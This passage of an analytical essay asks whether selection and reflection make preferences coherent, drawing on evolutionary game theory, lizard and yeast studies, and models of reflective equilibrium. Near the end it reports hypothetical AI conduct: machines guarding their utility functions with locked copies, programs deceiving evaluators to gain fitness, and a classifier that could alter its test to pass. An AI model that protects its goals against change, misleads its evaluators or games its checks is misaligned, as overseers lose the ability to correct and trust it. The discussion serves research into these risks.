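Another commenter replied that money pumps are convincing as arguments about engineering, security and survival, but not as rules about which preferences are permissible. On this view, they show which properties preferences need to remain stable among adversaries. The first commenter accepted that adversaries could have selected for partial coherence in humans, but doubted that future AI systems would face similar pressure.

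The survival reading answers the first commenter's objection in the case of evolution. An animal that stops minding the loss of food will still starve if it loses enough, so selection can act against its cyclic preferences. But the argument then depends on the adversaries. If they can't detect the cycle, or if they undercut one another, cyclic preferences may be stable. The fireflies' adversaries are deadly, but they put no selective pressure on cycles.

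The second commenter also gave an example without an adversary, in which a creature has circular preferences about being near apples, bananas and carrots. If it finds all three in one room, it might walk between them forever. The commenter conceded that the creature could come to enjoy the walking, so that the resources it used would no longer be wasted, but added that it would then compete less well for those resources. Omohundro's traveller wastes fuel and time in the same way.

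## Whether selection itself settles down

The claim that selection removes wasteful cycling assumes that a better variant appears, replaces the worse one and stays. This happens if the new variant is better whatever the rest of the population does, but the success of many behaviours depends on what others do. A male that fights every rival may do well while most rivals back down, and badly once most rivals fight too. Each change in the population then alters which behaviour selection favours next, so the population may never stop changing.

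### The replicator equation

The standard model of this process is the replicator equation. Suppose that each individual inherits one of several strategies. Let *x* be a strategy's share of the population, *f* its fitness, and *F* the average fitness of the whole population. Then

rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − *F*).

A strategy with fitness 0.2 above the average gains two percentage points per unit of time when it makes up 10% of the population, and ten when it makes up half. The equation leaves out mutation, so a strategy that is absent at the start never appears.

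In rock, paper, scissors, let a win add *a* to an individual's fitness and a defeat subtract *b*, while a tie changes nothing. If individuals meet at random, and *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares of rock, paper and scissors, their fitnesses are

- rock: *a* × *s* − *b* × *p*
- paper: *a* × *r* − *b* × *s*
- scissors: *a* × *p* − *b* × *r*

When each share is one third, all three fitnesses are equal, so the even mix is a fixed point. To find out whether the population reaches it, we can follow the product *r* × *p* × *s*. This product is largest at the even mix and falls to zero if any strategy disappears. Its growth rate is the sum of the three strategies' growth rates, which works out as

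(*a* − *b*) × (1 − 3 × (*rp* + *ps* + *sr*)).

The second bracket is zero at the even mix and positive everywhere else, so the outcome depends only on whether *a* is larger than *b*. For example, these are the growth rates when the population is 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors:

| Gain and loss | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Sum | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 2, *b* = 1 | −0.21 | 0.49 | −0.21 | 0.07 | Spirals in to the even mix |
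| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | Circles forever |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | −0.09 | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.07 | Spirals outwards |

Paper is spreading in all three cases because rock is common. Scissors will spread next, and then rock. The cases differ in how fast rare strategies grow and decline. When nearly everyone plays rock, the few paper players increase at a rate of about *a*, while the few scissors players decline at a rate of about *b*. If *a* is larger, rare strategies recover faster than they decline, so the swings get smaller. If *b* is larger, each strategy comes closer to extinction with each cycle.

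In the equation, an outward spiral never quite eliminates any strategy. Real populations are finite, however, and Masuda (2008), in *Oscillatory dynamics in evolutionary games are suppressed by heterogeneous adaptation rates*, explains that the swings then usually grow until only one strategy is left. Selection has settled in a sense, but not on the best strategy, since the survivor would lose to one of the two that died out. Limiting contact to near neighbours can prevent these extinctions. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes an experiment in which three competing populations of *E. coli* coexisted when they interacted locally, but one took over when they mixed widely.

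Selection can also fail to settle with only two strategies, if the population changes in jumps, one generation at a time. Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Deciphering chaos in evolutionary games*, give an example in which each strategy does better when it is rare. The share *x* of one strategy changes each generation by

*x* × (1 − *x*) × (5.34 − 11.84 × *x*).

The fixed point is about 0.451, and in continuous time the population would settle there. In discrete time, it at first overshoots by more with each step. Starting from 0.450, the share goes to 0.453, 0.447, 0.458, 0.437, 0.478 and 0.398, then keeps varying chaotically without ever repeating exactly.

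### Whether bad strategies die out

Even if a population never settles, selection might remove plainly bad strategies. Suppose that some birds attack reflections and otherwise identical birds don't, and that attacking lowers fitness by at least 0.01 whatever other birds do. Attacking reflections is then a dominated strategy. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of the ratio of attackers to non-attackers changes at a rate equal to their difference in fitness, because the population average cancels out. The ratio therefore halves at least once every 70 units of time, however much the rest of the population cycles.

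In 1992 the economists Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang extended this result to many other processes. Viossat (2018), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives a short version of the proof. The main condition is that a strategy with a higher payoff must always grow at a higher percentage rate. If the same is true of mixtures of strategies, selection also eliminates any strategy that does worse than some mixture. Every strategy must be present at the start.

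In the same year, Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer showed that a strategy dominated by a mixture can survive when generations are separate. The reason is that offspring numbers multiply from one generation to the next, so a steady strategy can outgrow a variable one with a higher average. Suppose that wet and dry years alternate, and that three types of insect leave these numbers of offspring:

| Type | Wet year | Dry year | Growth over two years |
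|---|---|---|---|
| Wet specialist | 4 | 1 | 4-fold |
| Dry specialist | 1 | 4 | 4-fold |
| Generalist | 2.2 | 2.2 | 4.84-fold |

An equal mixture of the two specialists averages 2.5 offspring in every year, so it dominates the generalist, yet the generalist takes over. In a game, changes in other players' behaviour would have the same effect as the weather.

This isn't a serious problem for the claim that selection removes waste. The generalist survives only because no insect inherits the mixture of specialists. A type whose young each became one specialist or the other at random would leave an average of 2.5 offspring every year and outgrow the generalist. Viossat's analysis implies that the effect also fades when the game accounts for only a small part of an animal's reproduction. If every insect in the example left ten more offspring each year, the specialists would grow 154-fold in two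 years and the generalist about 149-fold.

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, found a more serious exception, in which a strategy survives even though a single available alternative always does better. Their theorem concerns populations whose members can switch strategies. It uses the idea of a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. The theorem has four conditions:

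- Small changes in payoffs or in the population have only small effects on how the population changes.
- Strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow.
- The population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- If an unused strategy would be the best choice, some individuals start using it.

A simple version of the proof starts with a game of rock, paper, scissors in which losses exceed gains, so the population keeps cycling. It then adds a fourth strategy, Twin, that is identical to scissors. Because the two do equally well, individuals who switch strategies are equally likely to take up either. The two become equally common, and each repeatedly rises above one sixth of the population. The last step makes Twin slightly worse than scissors in every match. Twin is now dominated, but such a small change only slightly alters the cycle, so Twin persists.

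Twin survives because individuals look for a good strategy and don't always find the best one. When paper is common, someone playing rock does badly and may switch to Twin, which beats paper. If the population stopped changing, people would have time to discover that scissors does even better, and Twin would disappear. But while the population keeps cycling, Twin gains new users every time paper becomes common.

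Twin can survive even when its disadvantage isn't tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm ran simulations in which a win scored 1 and a loss scored −2. When individuals compared other strategies' payoffs with their own, Twin repeatedly reached 10% of the population even if it scored 0.31 less than scissors in every match. When they compared those payoffs with the population average instead, Twin reached 10% only if its disadvantage was 0.14 or less.

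Genes don't spread this way, because offspring inherit their parents' strategy. New Twins come only from existing Twins, so the argument about ratios applies. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that the argument depends on exact copying. In one of their examples, Twin survived when the process was 90% copying and 10% switching directly to better strategies. But mutation isn't much like such switching, because it doesn't preferentially produce strategies that are currently doing well.

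The theorem is therefore more relevant to habits that animals or people learn than to inherited ones. Learning from others can preserve bad habits too. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) shows that a dominated strategy can persist if people copy others in a way that favours rare strategies. For example, someone might list the fishing techniques they have seen and try one at random. They would then be as likely to pick a bad technique they had seen one person use as a good one they had seen fifty people use.

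### Whether any rule always reaches equilibrium

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no rule in a very general class reaches equilibrium in every game, in a strict sense of convergence. The class consists of rules in which the players' present strategies determine what they do next, without chance, and in which players who have reached a Nash equilibrium stay there. Replacing the replicator equation or one of its relatives with another rule in this class would therefore not guarantee equilibrium in that sense.

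The proof uses a game in which two players have three strategies each and the Nash equilibria form a closed ring. A rule that converged would have to draw the whole strategy space, which has no hole, onto that ring. This is impossible for the same reason that nobody can pull the skin of a drum onto its rim without tearing it.

The theorem rules out a reliable approach to equilibrium, but it leaves open whether undisturbed players might always end up at one. Suppose a rule moves every point on the drum northwards and slows it to a halt at the rim, so that every point inside ends up on the rim. Milionis and colleagues argue that this rule isn't a counterexample, because it doesn't converge in their strict sense. A point just inside the southern rim crosses the whole drum to reach the northern one, so tiny disturbances could carry the players round the rim and across the middle again and again.

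The game is also unusual, since most small changes to its payoffs would break up the ring. In games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues show that a convergent rule always exists, because a rule can head straight for an equilibrium chosen in advance. But someone has to find that equilibrium first, and no known method does this efficiently in every game. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a convergent rule whose steps were easy to compute, finding equilibria would be easy too, which computer scientists think is unlikely.

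Getting close to equilibrium can be just as hard. An earlier version of the theorem, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), describes a family of games, with payoffs from 0 to 1, in which no such rule converges even to states where each player could gain at most about 0.09 by switching. This result assumes that players stay put whenever they are that close. Rules that involve chance can do better. Players who kept switching to random strategies would eventually land near an equilibrium, though it could take extremely long.

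Rock, paper, scissors had already shown that a population under natural selection need not settle. The theorem shows that replacing selection with a cleverer way of adapting would not always make the population settle.

Recent work also makes it easier to tell which cycles last. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give an efficient test of whether a given cycle is stable, meaning that populations that start near it will approach it. The test gives the same answer for the replicator equation as for a process in which players always move towards their best response. In some games the answer doesn't even depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose that three species can each be active by day or by night. Species A does better when it is active at a different time from B, B does better at a different time from C, and C at a different time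 from A:

| A | B | C | Species that gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Night | Day | C |
| Day | Night | Night | B |
| Day | Day | Night | A |
| Night | Day | Night | C |
| Night | Day | Day | B |
| Night | Night | Day | A |

Each switch leads to the next row, and the last switch leads back to the first row. Only one species can gain at each step, so there is no way out of the loop. Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that such a loop always attracts populations that follow the replicator equation.

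A cycle among populations can also be better for their members than the equilibrium. At the equilibrium of this game, half of each species is active by day and half by night, so each species avoids the one it needs to avoid only half the time. On the loop, two of the three species avoid theirs completely at every step.

### Side-blotched lizards

The best-known biological example of rock, paper, scissors is the side-blotched lizard of the western United States and Mexico. Males with orange throats are aggressive, hold large territories with many females, and outcompete males with blue throats. Yellow-throated males look like females and sneak into orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates and keep yellow males away from them. Sinervo and Lively (1996), in *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies*, estimated payoffs from field data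 and used them in a model of the three types. The model predicted that the types' frequencies would oscillate, as they did over six years of observation.

A much longer study, *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (Friedman, Magnani and colleagues, 2017), suggests that the colour frequencies in these lizards would settle if their surroundings stopped changing. It used a census of one Californian population from 1990 to 2013, and three populations that researchers had started on separate rock outcrops in 1999, each with a different colour as the most common. Friedman and colleagues then looked for the payoffs that best explained how the frequencies changed from year to year.

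They found the expected cycle of winners, but also that each colour did worst when it was itself the common one. In the notation above, *b* would be negative, because even the losing colour did better against a common type than that type did against itself. Such a population spirals inwards. With average temperatures and population density, it should reach a stable mix of about 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within five to eight years, even if one colour starts out far more common.

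The real populations keep oscillating, in cycles of about four or five years, because hot summers and changes in density alter the payoffs. Friedman and colleagues describe the lizards as chasing an erratic moving target. The four populations started at very different points in the cycle but were roughly in step within a decade, which fits this explanation because they shared the same weather. So the lizards are good evidence that selection can keep changing direction, but not that it would do so forever in a constant environment.

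The game has ended in some places because one of the types disappeared. Researchers have identified seven independent losses of the yellow type and two of the blue across the species' range. A new type can also end a long balance, as a recently evolved white-throated type seems to be doing to an old three-colour system in European wall lizards.

The genetics of side-blotched lizards are also more complicated than three strategies passing unchanged from father to son. In *The genetics, evolution and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl and colleagues (2026) found that two gene variants produce the three types, and that the effects of one variant depend on circumstances. The replicator equation is therefore only an approximation for these lizards.

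### A yeast that loses to its own ancestor

In the lizards, the three competing types live side by side. Buskirk, Rokes and Lang (2020), in *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast*, found a similar pattern along a single line of descent. They used frozen samples from yeast populations that had evolved in the laboratory for 1,000 generations, and made cells from different times compete with one another.

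One experiment compared cells from the same population at the start, at generation 335 and at generation 1,000. The middle cells were 3.8% fitter than the original cells, and the late cells were 1.2% fitter than the middle ones. Yet the late cells often lost to the original cells, although the two gains together implied that they should be about 5% fitter. The late cells lost more easily when they started out rare.

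The cause was a virus that lives inside the yeast and passes from mother cell to daughter. It produces a toxin that kills other yeast and gives its host immunity to that toxin. By generation 335 the virus in this population no longer produced toxin, and by generation 1,000 it no longer provided immunity either. Meanwhile the yeast had acquired useful mutations of its own. The late cells grew well among their neighbours, which produced no toxin, but the original cells could still poison them. When the researchers removed the virus from the original cells, the late cells were 4.3% fitter than them at every starting frequency.

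The virus stopped producing toxin even though producing it did not detectably reduce the yeast's fitness. To find out why, Buskirk and colleagues put the original virus and mutant forms into the same cells and grew them through a series of single-cell transfers. Every line lost the ability to kill, because the mutant viruses outcompeted the original inside the cell. Once no cell nearby produced toxin, selection no longer maintained immunity to it. Selection was therefore acting on the yeast and the virus at the same time, much as selection within a fruit fly can favour one chromosome at the expense of the fly.

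Similar changes occurred in other populations. Of 142 populations descended from the same ancestor, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had also lost immunity. But Buskirk and colleagues tested only one population for the full pattern of wins and losses, and they knew of no other confirmed case along a line of descent.

In their commentary *Failure to progress* (2021), Greig and Ono write that the experiments confirm that natural selection can reduce fitness. This is true only if we measure fitness against the original cells, because each new type was fitter than the cells it replaced. The yeast also didn't cycle back to an earlier type. No population regained killing or immunity after losing it, and the original cells came back only because the researchers had kept them in a freezer. But a toxin-producing strain arriving from elsewhere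 could have undone 1,000 generations of apparent progress.

### Cycling populations and the goals of individuals

In the replicator equation, the share of rock players falls because they leave fewer offspring, not because they switch to paper. Cycles across generations are therefore not evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences or get stuck in loops.

They do count against the idea that selection favours one lasting set of goals. Suppose one type of male likes confronting rivals, another likes staying close to a mate, and a third likes going unnoticed. If these preferences are inherited, and each type beats one of the others and loses to the third, selection favours each in turn. With equal gains and losses, each type averages one third of the population over a full cycle, so in the long run selection favours none of them.

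If animals value things like confrontation for their own sake, the three kinds of male differ in their goals, and not just in how they pursue a shared goal of having offspring. A male that likes confrontation may then have great-grandsons in a population where most males have a different goal.

Selection can still remove wasteful loops from such a population. Suppose that some males of each type also attack their reflections, and that this always makes their fitness 0.01 lower than that of males of the same type that don't. Over 700 units of time, the ratio of attackers to non-attackers within each type would fall about 1,100-fold, while the three types kept replacing one another as before. Selection would have made individual males less prone to loops without bringing them any closer to wanting the same things.

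## Whether consistent behaviour implies that reflection settles

The three kinds of male lizard may never come to want the same things, but each male could still have stable goals. The last step in the argument from selection to reflective coherence is about what one such creature would conclude if it could examine its values.

The argument starts from the claim that selection has made people approximate agents, so most of their values already fit together. When people reflect, they look for the remaining conflicts and resolve them. If the number of conflicts is limited and each revision removes one, the conflicts must eventually run out. People's values should also end up close to where they began, because there was little to fix.

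The main objection is that selection acted on what people's ancestors did in recurring situations, such as finding food and raising children. Few of those ancestors can have spent years asking whether their basic values were right. If 1 in 1,000 did, and a tendency to keep cycling through the same answers reduced their number of offspring by 1%, the selection coefficient would be 0.00001. That is a fifth of the threshold for an effective population size of 10,000, so selection could not remove the tendency.

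Stronger selection wouldn't necessarily make reflection settle, because it would favour whatever conclusions led to more children. For example, someone who settles permanently on celibacy leaves no descendants, while someone who changes their mind about ethics every week might have many.

A defender can reply that selection didn't need to act on moral philosophy directly. People who noticed contradictions in a plan, or in a neighbour's story, probably did better than people who didn't, and they could use the same ability on their own values. This is plausible, but we still need to know whether someone who is good at finding and fixing conflicts through reflection will run out of them.

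### A revision that leads back to the start

Suppose that a teacher ranks three values and follows the higher one whenever two of them conflict. She begins with honesty first, fairness second and kindness third. She also has firm opinions about three cases:

- A dying friend asks whether his novel is good. It isn't, but she thinks she should praise it, so kindness should beat honesty.
- A pupil she likes badly needs the only scholarship, but another pupil has earned it. She thinks she should give it to the other pupil, so fairness should beat kindness.
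- An examiner has marked some pupils too harshly, and she could correct this only by secretly changing the marks. She thinks she shouldn't, so honesty should beat fairness.

Whenever her ranking gives the wrong answer in a case, she moves the value that should have won to the top and leaves the other two in the same order. She considers the cases one after another:

| Ranking before | Case | Value that should win | Ranking after |
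|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, fairness, kindness | Novel | Kindness | Kindness, honesty, fairness |
| Kindness, honesty, fairness | Scholarship | Fairness | Fairness, kindness, honesty |
| Fairness, kindness, honesty | Marks | Honesty | Honesty, fairness, kindness |

After three revisions, she is back where she started. Each ranking agrees with two of her three opinions and conflicts with the third. Each revision fixes that conflict but creates another, so she always has exactly one. The argument that people must run out of conflicts doesn't cover this case.

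Her behaviour could look consistent throughout, because each ranking is transitive and cases like these are rare. On most days the honest act is also the fair and kind one, so an observer could predict her actions very well. She would pass the test for an approximate agent even though her reflection never settles.

She could escape the cycle by giving up one of her opinions, but her final ranking would depend on which one. She would end with honesty first if she gave up her opinion about the novel, kindness first if she gave up the one about the scholarship, and fairness first if she gave up the one about the marks. She could also keep all three opinions if she stopped ranking her values and instead weighed how much is at stake in each case. A small lie to a dying man, for example, may matter less than a secret change to official marks. Many people would probably do this, so the example shows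 that revision can cycle but not that it usually does.

A commenter on *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* suggested a similar loop in a person's judgements about their own life. Someone might change their situation in small steps, through fame, company or drugs, and judge each step better than the last. They might still prefer their original situation if they compared it directly with the result.

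### Whether a reflective equilibrium could contain a cycle

Members of LessWrong have argued about whether such a cycle could survive reflection. One member described reflective equilibrium as the fixed point people reach by resolving inconsistencies one at a time, and said that in practice this always produces a single consistent set of preferences. The member accepted that an unresolvable inconsistency could in theory produce a cycle, but thought reasonable starting assumptions would prevent it.

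Starting assumptions could prevent it. If the teacher assumed that honesty can never come last, she would have to stop before the second revision took effect. But the assumption would then determine her answer, and someone who assumed the same about kindness would stop elsewhere.

The other person in the exchange offered their own preferences as a counterexample. After years of reflection, they still rejected independence and continuity, two of the axioms needed for a utility function over gambles. Independence requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. Continuity requires that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst be exactly as good as the middle one.

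The first person replied that reflection changes only what people say they prefer. For example, someone might say that killing is never acceptable, then allow an exception for self-defence when asked. On this view, they had always accepted the exception but forgot to mention it. The second person asked how much more reflection they would need before their own case counted as a real counterexample. This is a fair question, because if the answer is always "more", nothing could disprove the claim that people's true preferences are consistent.

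The second person accepted transitivity, so their case was not an example of a cycle. If their report is accurate, it shows that a person's reflection can settle without producing a utility function.

Some economists make a similar assumption about hidden preferences. They treat people's inconsistent decisions as mistakes and try to reconstruct what those people would have preferred if nothing had distorted their reasoning, a practice that *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* criticises. An economist who tried this with the teacher would find three rankings that each fit two of her opinions, and nothing else about her need favour one of the three.

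Two other members of the forum, Wei Dai and Marcello, worried that reflection is chaotic and has several possible end points. These are separate problems. When there are several end points, a small difference can decide which one a person reaches, but they still settle. For example, two people with the same values might reach different final views because they read the same two books in a different order. A chaotic process may never settle. A person might keep moving among several views because each time they reread an old argument, it seemed different in the light of what they had read since.

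### Two computer models of reflective equilibrium

The philosophers Baumgaertner and Lassiter studied where reflection leads by simulating groups of ten agents who each reflect alone. A moral case in their model is a string of five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which limits how much another case can differ from the typical one and still fall under the principle.

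The agents have intuitions about some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, an agent can ignore the intuition, change the typical case, change the tolerance, or postpone the decision. For example, an agent whose principle forbids all lying might decide that white lies don't count, or that its intuition about white lies was wrong.

Every agent in this model reaches an equilibrium, but only because Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model that way. An agent never reconsiders a case once it has accepted or rejected it. If it postpones a case, it loses its intuition about that case before looking at it again. It therefore considers each case at most twice and finishes within 64 steps. Baumgaertner and Lassiter explain that this prevents infinite loops. The teacher could not cycle endlessly under these rules, because she could not revisit cases she had already decided.

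The agents rarely reached the same equilibrium. When the ten agents began with different principles, they usually ended in nearly ten different equilibria. They still tended to diverge when they began with the same principle, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition was another possible reason to change the principle. Agents who stuck mainly to one way of resolving conflicts often agreed only if they also shared several other things, including their initial principle, the order in which they considered the cases, and their view of which features mattered most.

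Baumgaertner and Lassiter argue that real people would find it even harder to agree, since the model's simplifications make equilibrium easier to reach. This is a reasonable inference about agreement, but the model can't show whether one person's reflection would settle, because it assumes that reflection settles.

In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) used a different model, in which an agent has a set of commitments and a theory meant to explain them. The agent alternately picks the best theory for its commitments and the best commitments for its theory. It compares the options using a weighted score for how well the theory accounts for the commitments (0.55), how simple and wide-ranging the theory is (0.35), and how close the commitments are to the original ones (0.10).

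One of Freivogel's examples uses the trolley problem. The agent starts out believing that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a trolley from five people towards one, and that a bystander must not push a large man in front of it. It then adopts the theory that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This explains the first and third beliefs but contradicts the second, so the agent gives up the second and stops revising its beliefs.

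The score explains why the agent stops. At each adjustment the agent chooses the highest-scoring option, so the score can't fall. Freivogel's main simulations use seven sentences, and an agent can accept, reject or ignore each one, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible sets of commitments. The number of theories is also finite, so the score can't keep rising forever, and apart from ties the agent must eventually stop changing. The teacher has no such score, because if she counted her conflicts, she would find one after every revision.

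Freivogel's simulations did not assume that an agent would stop at a good place. A full equilibrium in this model is a state with the highest available score in which the theory fits the commitments exactly. Freivogel generated 13,000 sets of arguments at random and gave two agents different commitments for each:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that could reach a full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
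| Of these, agents that could reach only one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs with one equilibrium each that reached the same one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

Nearly half of the agents could stop only short of full equilibrium. Another 3,181 could reach different equilibria from the same starting point, because the model breaks ties at random.

But reflection did bring the agents closer together. At the start, only 7% of pairs of agents had commitments they could combine without contradiction. Among the equilibria they reached, the figure was 31%. Freivogel also tried every possible set of initial commitments with 30 sets of arguments. For a typical set of arguments, the 870 starting points that led to a full equilibrium reached only 22 different ones.

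Freivogel concludes that reflection can justify several views, but not just any view. The first claim is well supported. The second is true of whole sets of commitments, since most were not equilibria. It is weaker for individual sentences, because with every set of arguments, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another.

Both models also give agents a fixed list of things to think about. Wide reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, requires a person to consider all the relevant philosophical arguments, and people keep inventing new ones. Freivogel notes that a realistic example could easily have more than a hundred sentences. A hundred sentences would allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sets of commitments, with many more chances for ties and different end points.

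### Reasoning a way out of cyclic preferences

People who notice that their preferences are cyclic might still be able to repair them deliberately. Nissan-Rozen (2010), in *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?*, studied an agent who accepts transitivity, discovers that his preferences violate it, and sets out to change them. The agent also believes that some alternatives are better than others, whatever he prefers. His repairs should therefore depend on his beliefs about which alternatives are better.

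Nissan-Rozen states two conditions that seem natural for such repairs and proves that, if there are infinitely many alternatives, the agent must end up indifferent between all but two of them. The agent's preferences are then transitive, because options he is indifferent between can't form a cycle, but he has lost nearly all the preferences he wanted to put in order.

The hiker could lose his cyclic preferences in a similar way. If he scored each destination by how many others it beats, all three would get the same score. If he then adopted those scores as his preferences, he would be consistent, but he would no longer care which of the three he visited.

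The theorem requires infinitely many alternatives, so it doesn't apply to the hiker's three destinations or the teacher's three values. But such sets of alternatives are easy to find. For example, a holiday of between one and two weeks has infinitely many possible lengths. An agent could also avoid the result by rejecting one of the two conditions, or by denying that anything is better independently of what people prefer. If he denied this, though, he would have less to guide his repairs.

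Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) reached a related negative result in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*. They formalised the philosopher John Broome's account of how people reason and asked whether such reasoning can make people more rational. They found that it can't be relied on to make someone's attitudes consistent or to fill the gaps in them. This makes sense if reasoning mainly means drawing new conclusions from what one already accepts, since someone with two contradictory beliefs can draw conclusions from both and still hold both. They also assess how far their results reveal gaps in Broome's theory, or faults in choice theory and behavioural economics.

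### Whether foresight does what selection cannot

Selection can remove a flaw only after it has left some animals with fewer offspring, whereas a thinker who can imagine the flaw might remove it before it does any harm. In his 2007 talk, Omohundro used this difference to explain why self-improving machines should become more rational than animals. A machine that can examine and change its own design has an incentive to consider every situation in which it might waste resources. He therefore expected machines of very different designs to end up in the same small class of rational economic agents.

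The machines in this class all have utility functions, but the functions differ. Omohundro's examples include one machine that seeks wealth and another that seeks world peace. He also expected each machine to protect its utility function, for instance by keeping locked copies in safe places, because almost any change to that function would be a loss as judged by the machine's present goals.

Such a machine would be reflectively coherent in one sense, since further thought would no longer change its values. But it would have achieved this by protecting values it already had. The argument doesn't show how a machine with the teacher's three opinions would decide which ranking to protect.

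Grace (2021) argues more cautiously in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that incoherence creates incentives for change. As a result, an incoherent creature may reform itself, whatever produces it may make it more coherent, or more coherent rivals may outcompete it. To reform itself, the creature must notice its incoherence, care about it and be able to change.

Her example is a software assistant that arranges a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 for a membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant simply wanted to make those three choices. But if it actually wants a good membership and low costs, and has weighed them differently each time, it has a reason to change.

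Grace also imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are stationary, but Grace expects the second to drive off once the couple settle their disagreement. She uses the example to show that preferences can differ when behaviour doesn't. It also suggests that we can't predict the result of reflection from consistent behaviour alone, because the second car is as predictable as the first until the couple agree.

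Grace doesn't think the force towards coherence is overwhelming. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still aren't. She also doubts whether a truly incoherent creature must want to reform by its own standards, though she guesses that such creatures often do.

The teacher meets all three of Grace's conditions for self-reform. She notices each conflict, cares about it and changes her ranking, which is why she keeps cycling through the same rankings. If reflection took up too much of her time, she would have a reason to end the loop, but that reason wouldn't help her decide which of the three rankings to keep. So although foresight is better than selection at finding rare problems, finding a problem doesn't guarantee that it has one best solution.

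### Limits that self-improvement may not cross

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) doubts that learning and reflection always make a system more rational. He suspects that imperfect agents will sometimes improve themselves, but may face limits they can't cross this way. He compares them to someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1, who will pass every finite number but never reach ω, the first infinite number. To get to ω + 1, that person would have to start at ω. Similarly, an agent might need a certain kind of rationality before it could see any reason to acquire more.

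Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, gives the example of a program that learns to classify data. It could get a perfect score by changing its test so that every item belonged to the same class. In his experience, typical programs of this kind didn't do this even when they could, and only got better at classifying. He adds that random changes and selection might push systems past limits that self-improvement would not. If so, foresight and selection could each correct some things that the other could not.

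The comparison with counting is only an analogy, and Krueger offers it tentatively. Nobody has shown that rationality has levels arranged like these numbers. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which self-modification does remove a flaw. Suppose an agent is certain that 51 is prime, and no evidence can change its mind. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to build in this belief, because it expects any intelligent successor to work out for itself that 51 is prime. The successor will instead find that 51 is 3 × 17, and so not prime.

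This works because the successor can correct a mistaken belief about 51 by doing the arithmetic. It would not work the same way for values. An agent that values only paperclips does have a reason to give its successor the same value, because it doesn't expect the successor to discover that paperclips matter. The successor could correct a mistaken value in a similar way only if there are facts about what is valuable and thinkers can detect them.

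Another commenter pictured the possible sets of values as points on a flat plain. If convergent rationality is as Krueger describes it, the plain should have a hollow that gradually draws systems towards pursuing goals. The commenter saw no reason to expect one, and thought that values would drift as a system learned new things or changed its own program. Krueger replied that there are many arguments for expecting self-modification to push systems in a particular direction, but that they all seem to rely on unstated assumptions about how the system works inside.

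### Machines that design their successors

Harris (2026) combines selection with deliberate design in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In this model, AI programs design the next generation of programs, and people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, which is the program's fitness. A successor can be completely unlike its designer, and no program ever appears twice, so the possible histories form an endlessly branching tree.

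Harris proves that fitness need not rise, even when intelligent programs design their successors. The simplest counterexample is a line of programs in which each designs one successor that is less fit than itself. Fitness can also alternate forever between 1 and 2. If each stretch at one value is much longer than all the earlier stretches combined, even the long-run average never settles, because the latest stretch always mostly determines it.

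Harris then proves that fitness converges to the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, whose descendants all remain the same. Harris also gives an example in which every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, but average fitness keeps fluctuating, so this weaker condition isn't enough.

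Locking helps an excellent program spread, because without it the program's descendants might redesign themselves into something worse first. Suppose that locked copies of the program have fitness 2, while all the other programs have an average fitness of 1.5. The ratio of locked copies to others then grows by a third in each generation. If there is one locked copy for every 1,000 other programs at the start, locked copies are in the majority after 25 generations and outnumber the others by more than 1,700 to 1 after 50.

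This result is about fitness and doesn't imply that any program's reflection would reach an answer. A locked program has stopped changing, whether or not it would still approve of its values if it thought about them further. The model also leaves out communication between programs, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to what people or other programs do.

The highest fitness may not be what people want, either. Harris considers a case in which a program gains fitness both by being useful and by deceiving its evaluators. A program that scores 6 for usefulness and 3 for deception would then do better than an honest one that scores 8 for usefulness. Selection would favour both qualities and could settle on a program that is good at misleading people. Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement to reduce this risk.

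### Settling in a bad place

Armstrong has a similar concern about moral reflection. If a morality is finished once it is consistent and its holder no longer wants to change it, then the morality someone holds determines whether they keep reflecting. He argues that this makes mistakes particularly dangerous. Someone who is still dissatisfied after a mistake can correct it later, but a mistake that happens to produce a consistent morality ends the process.

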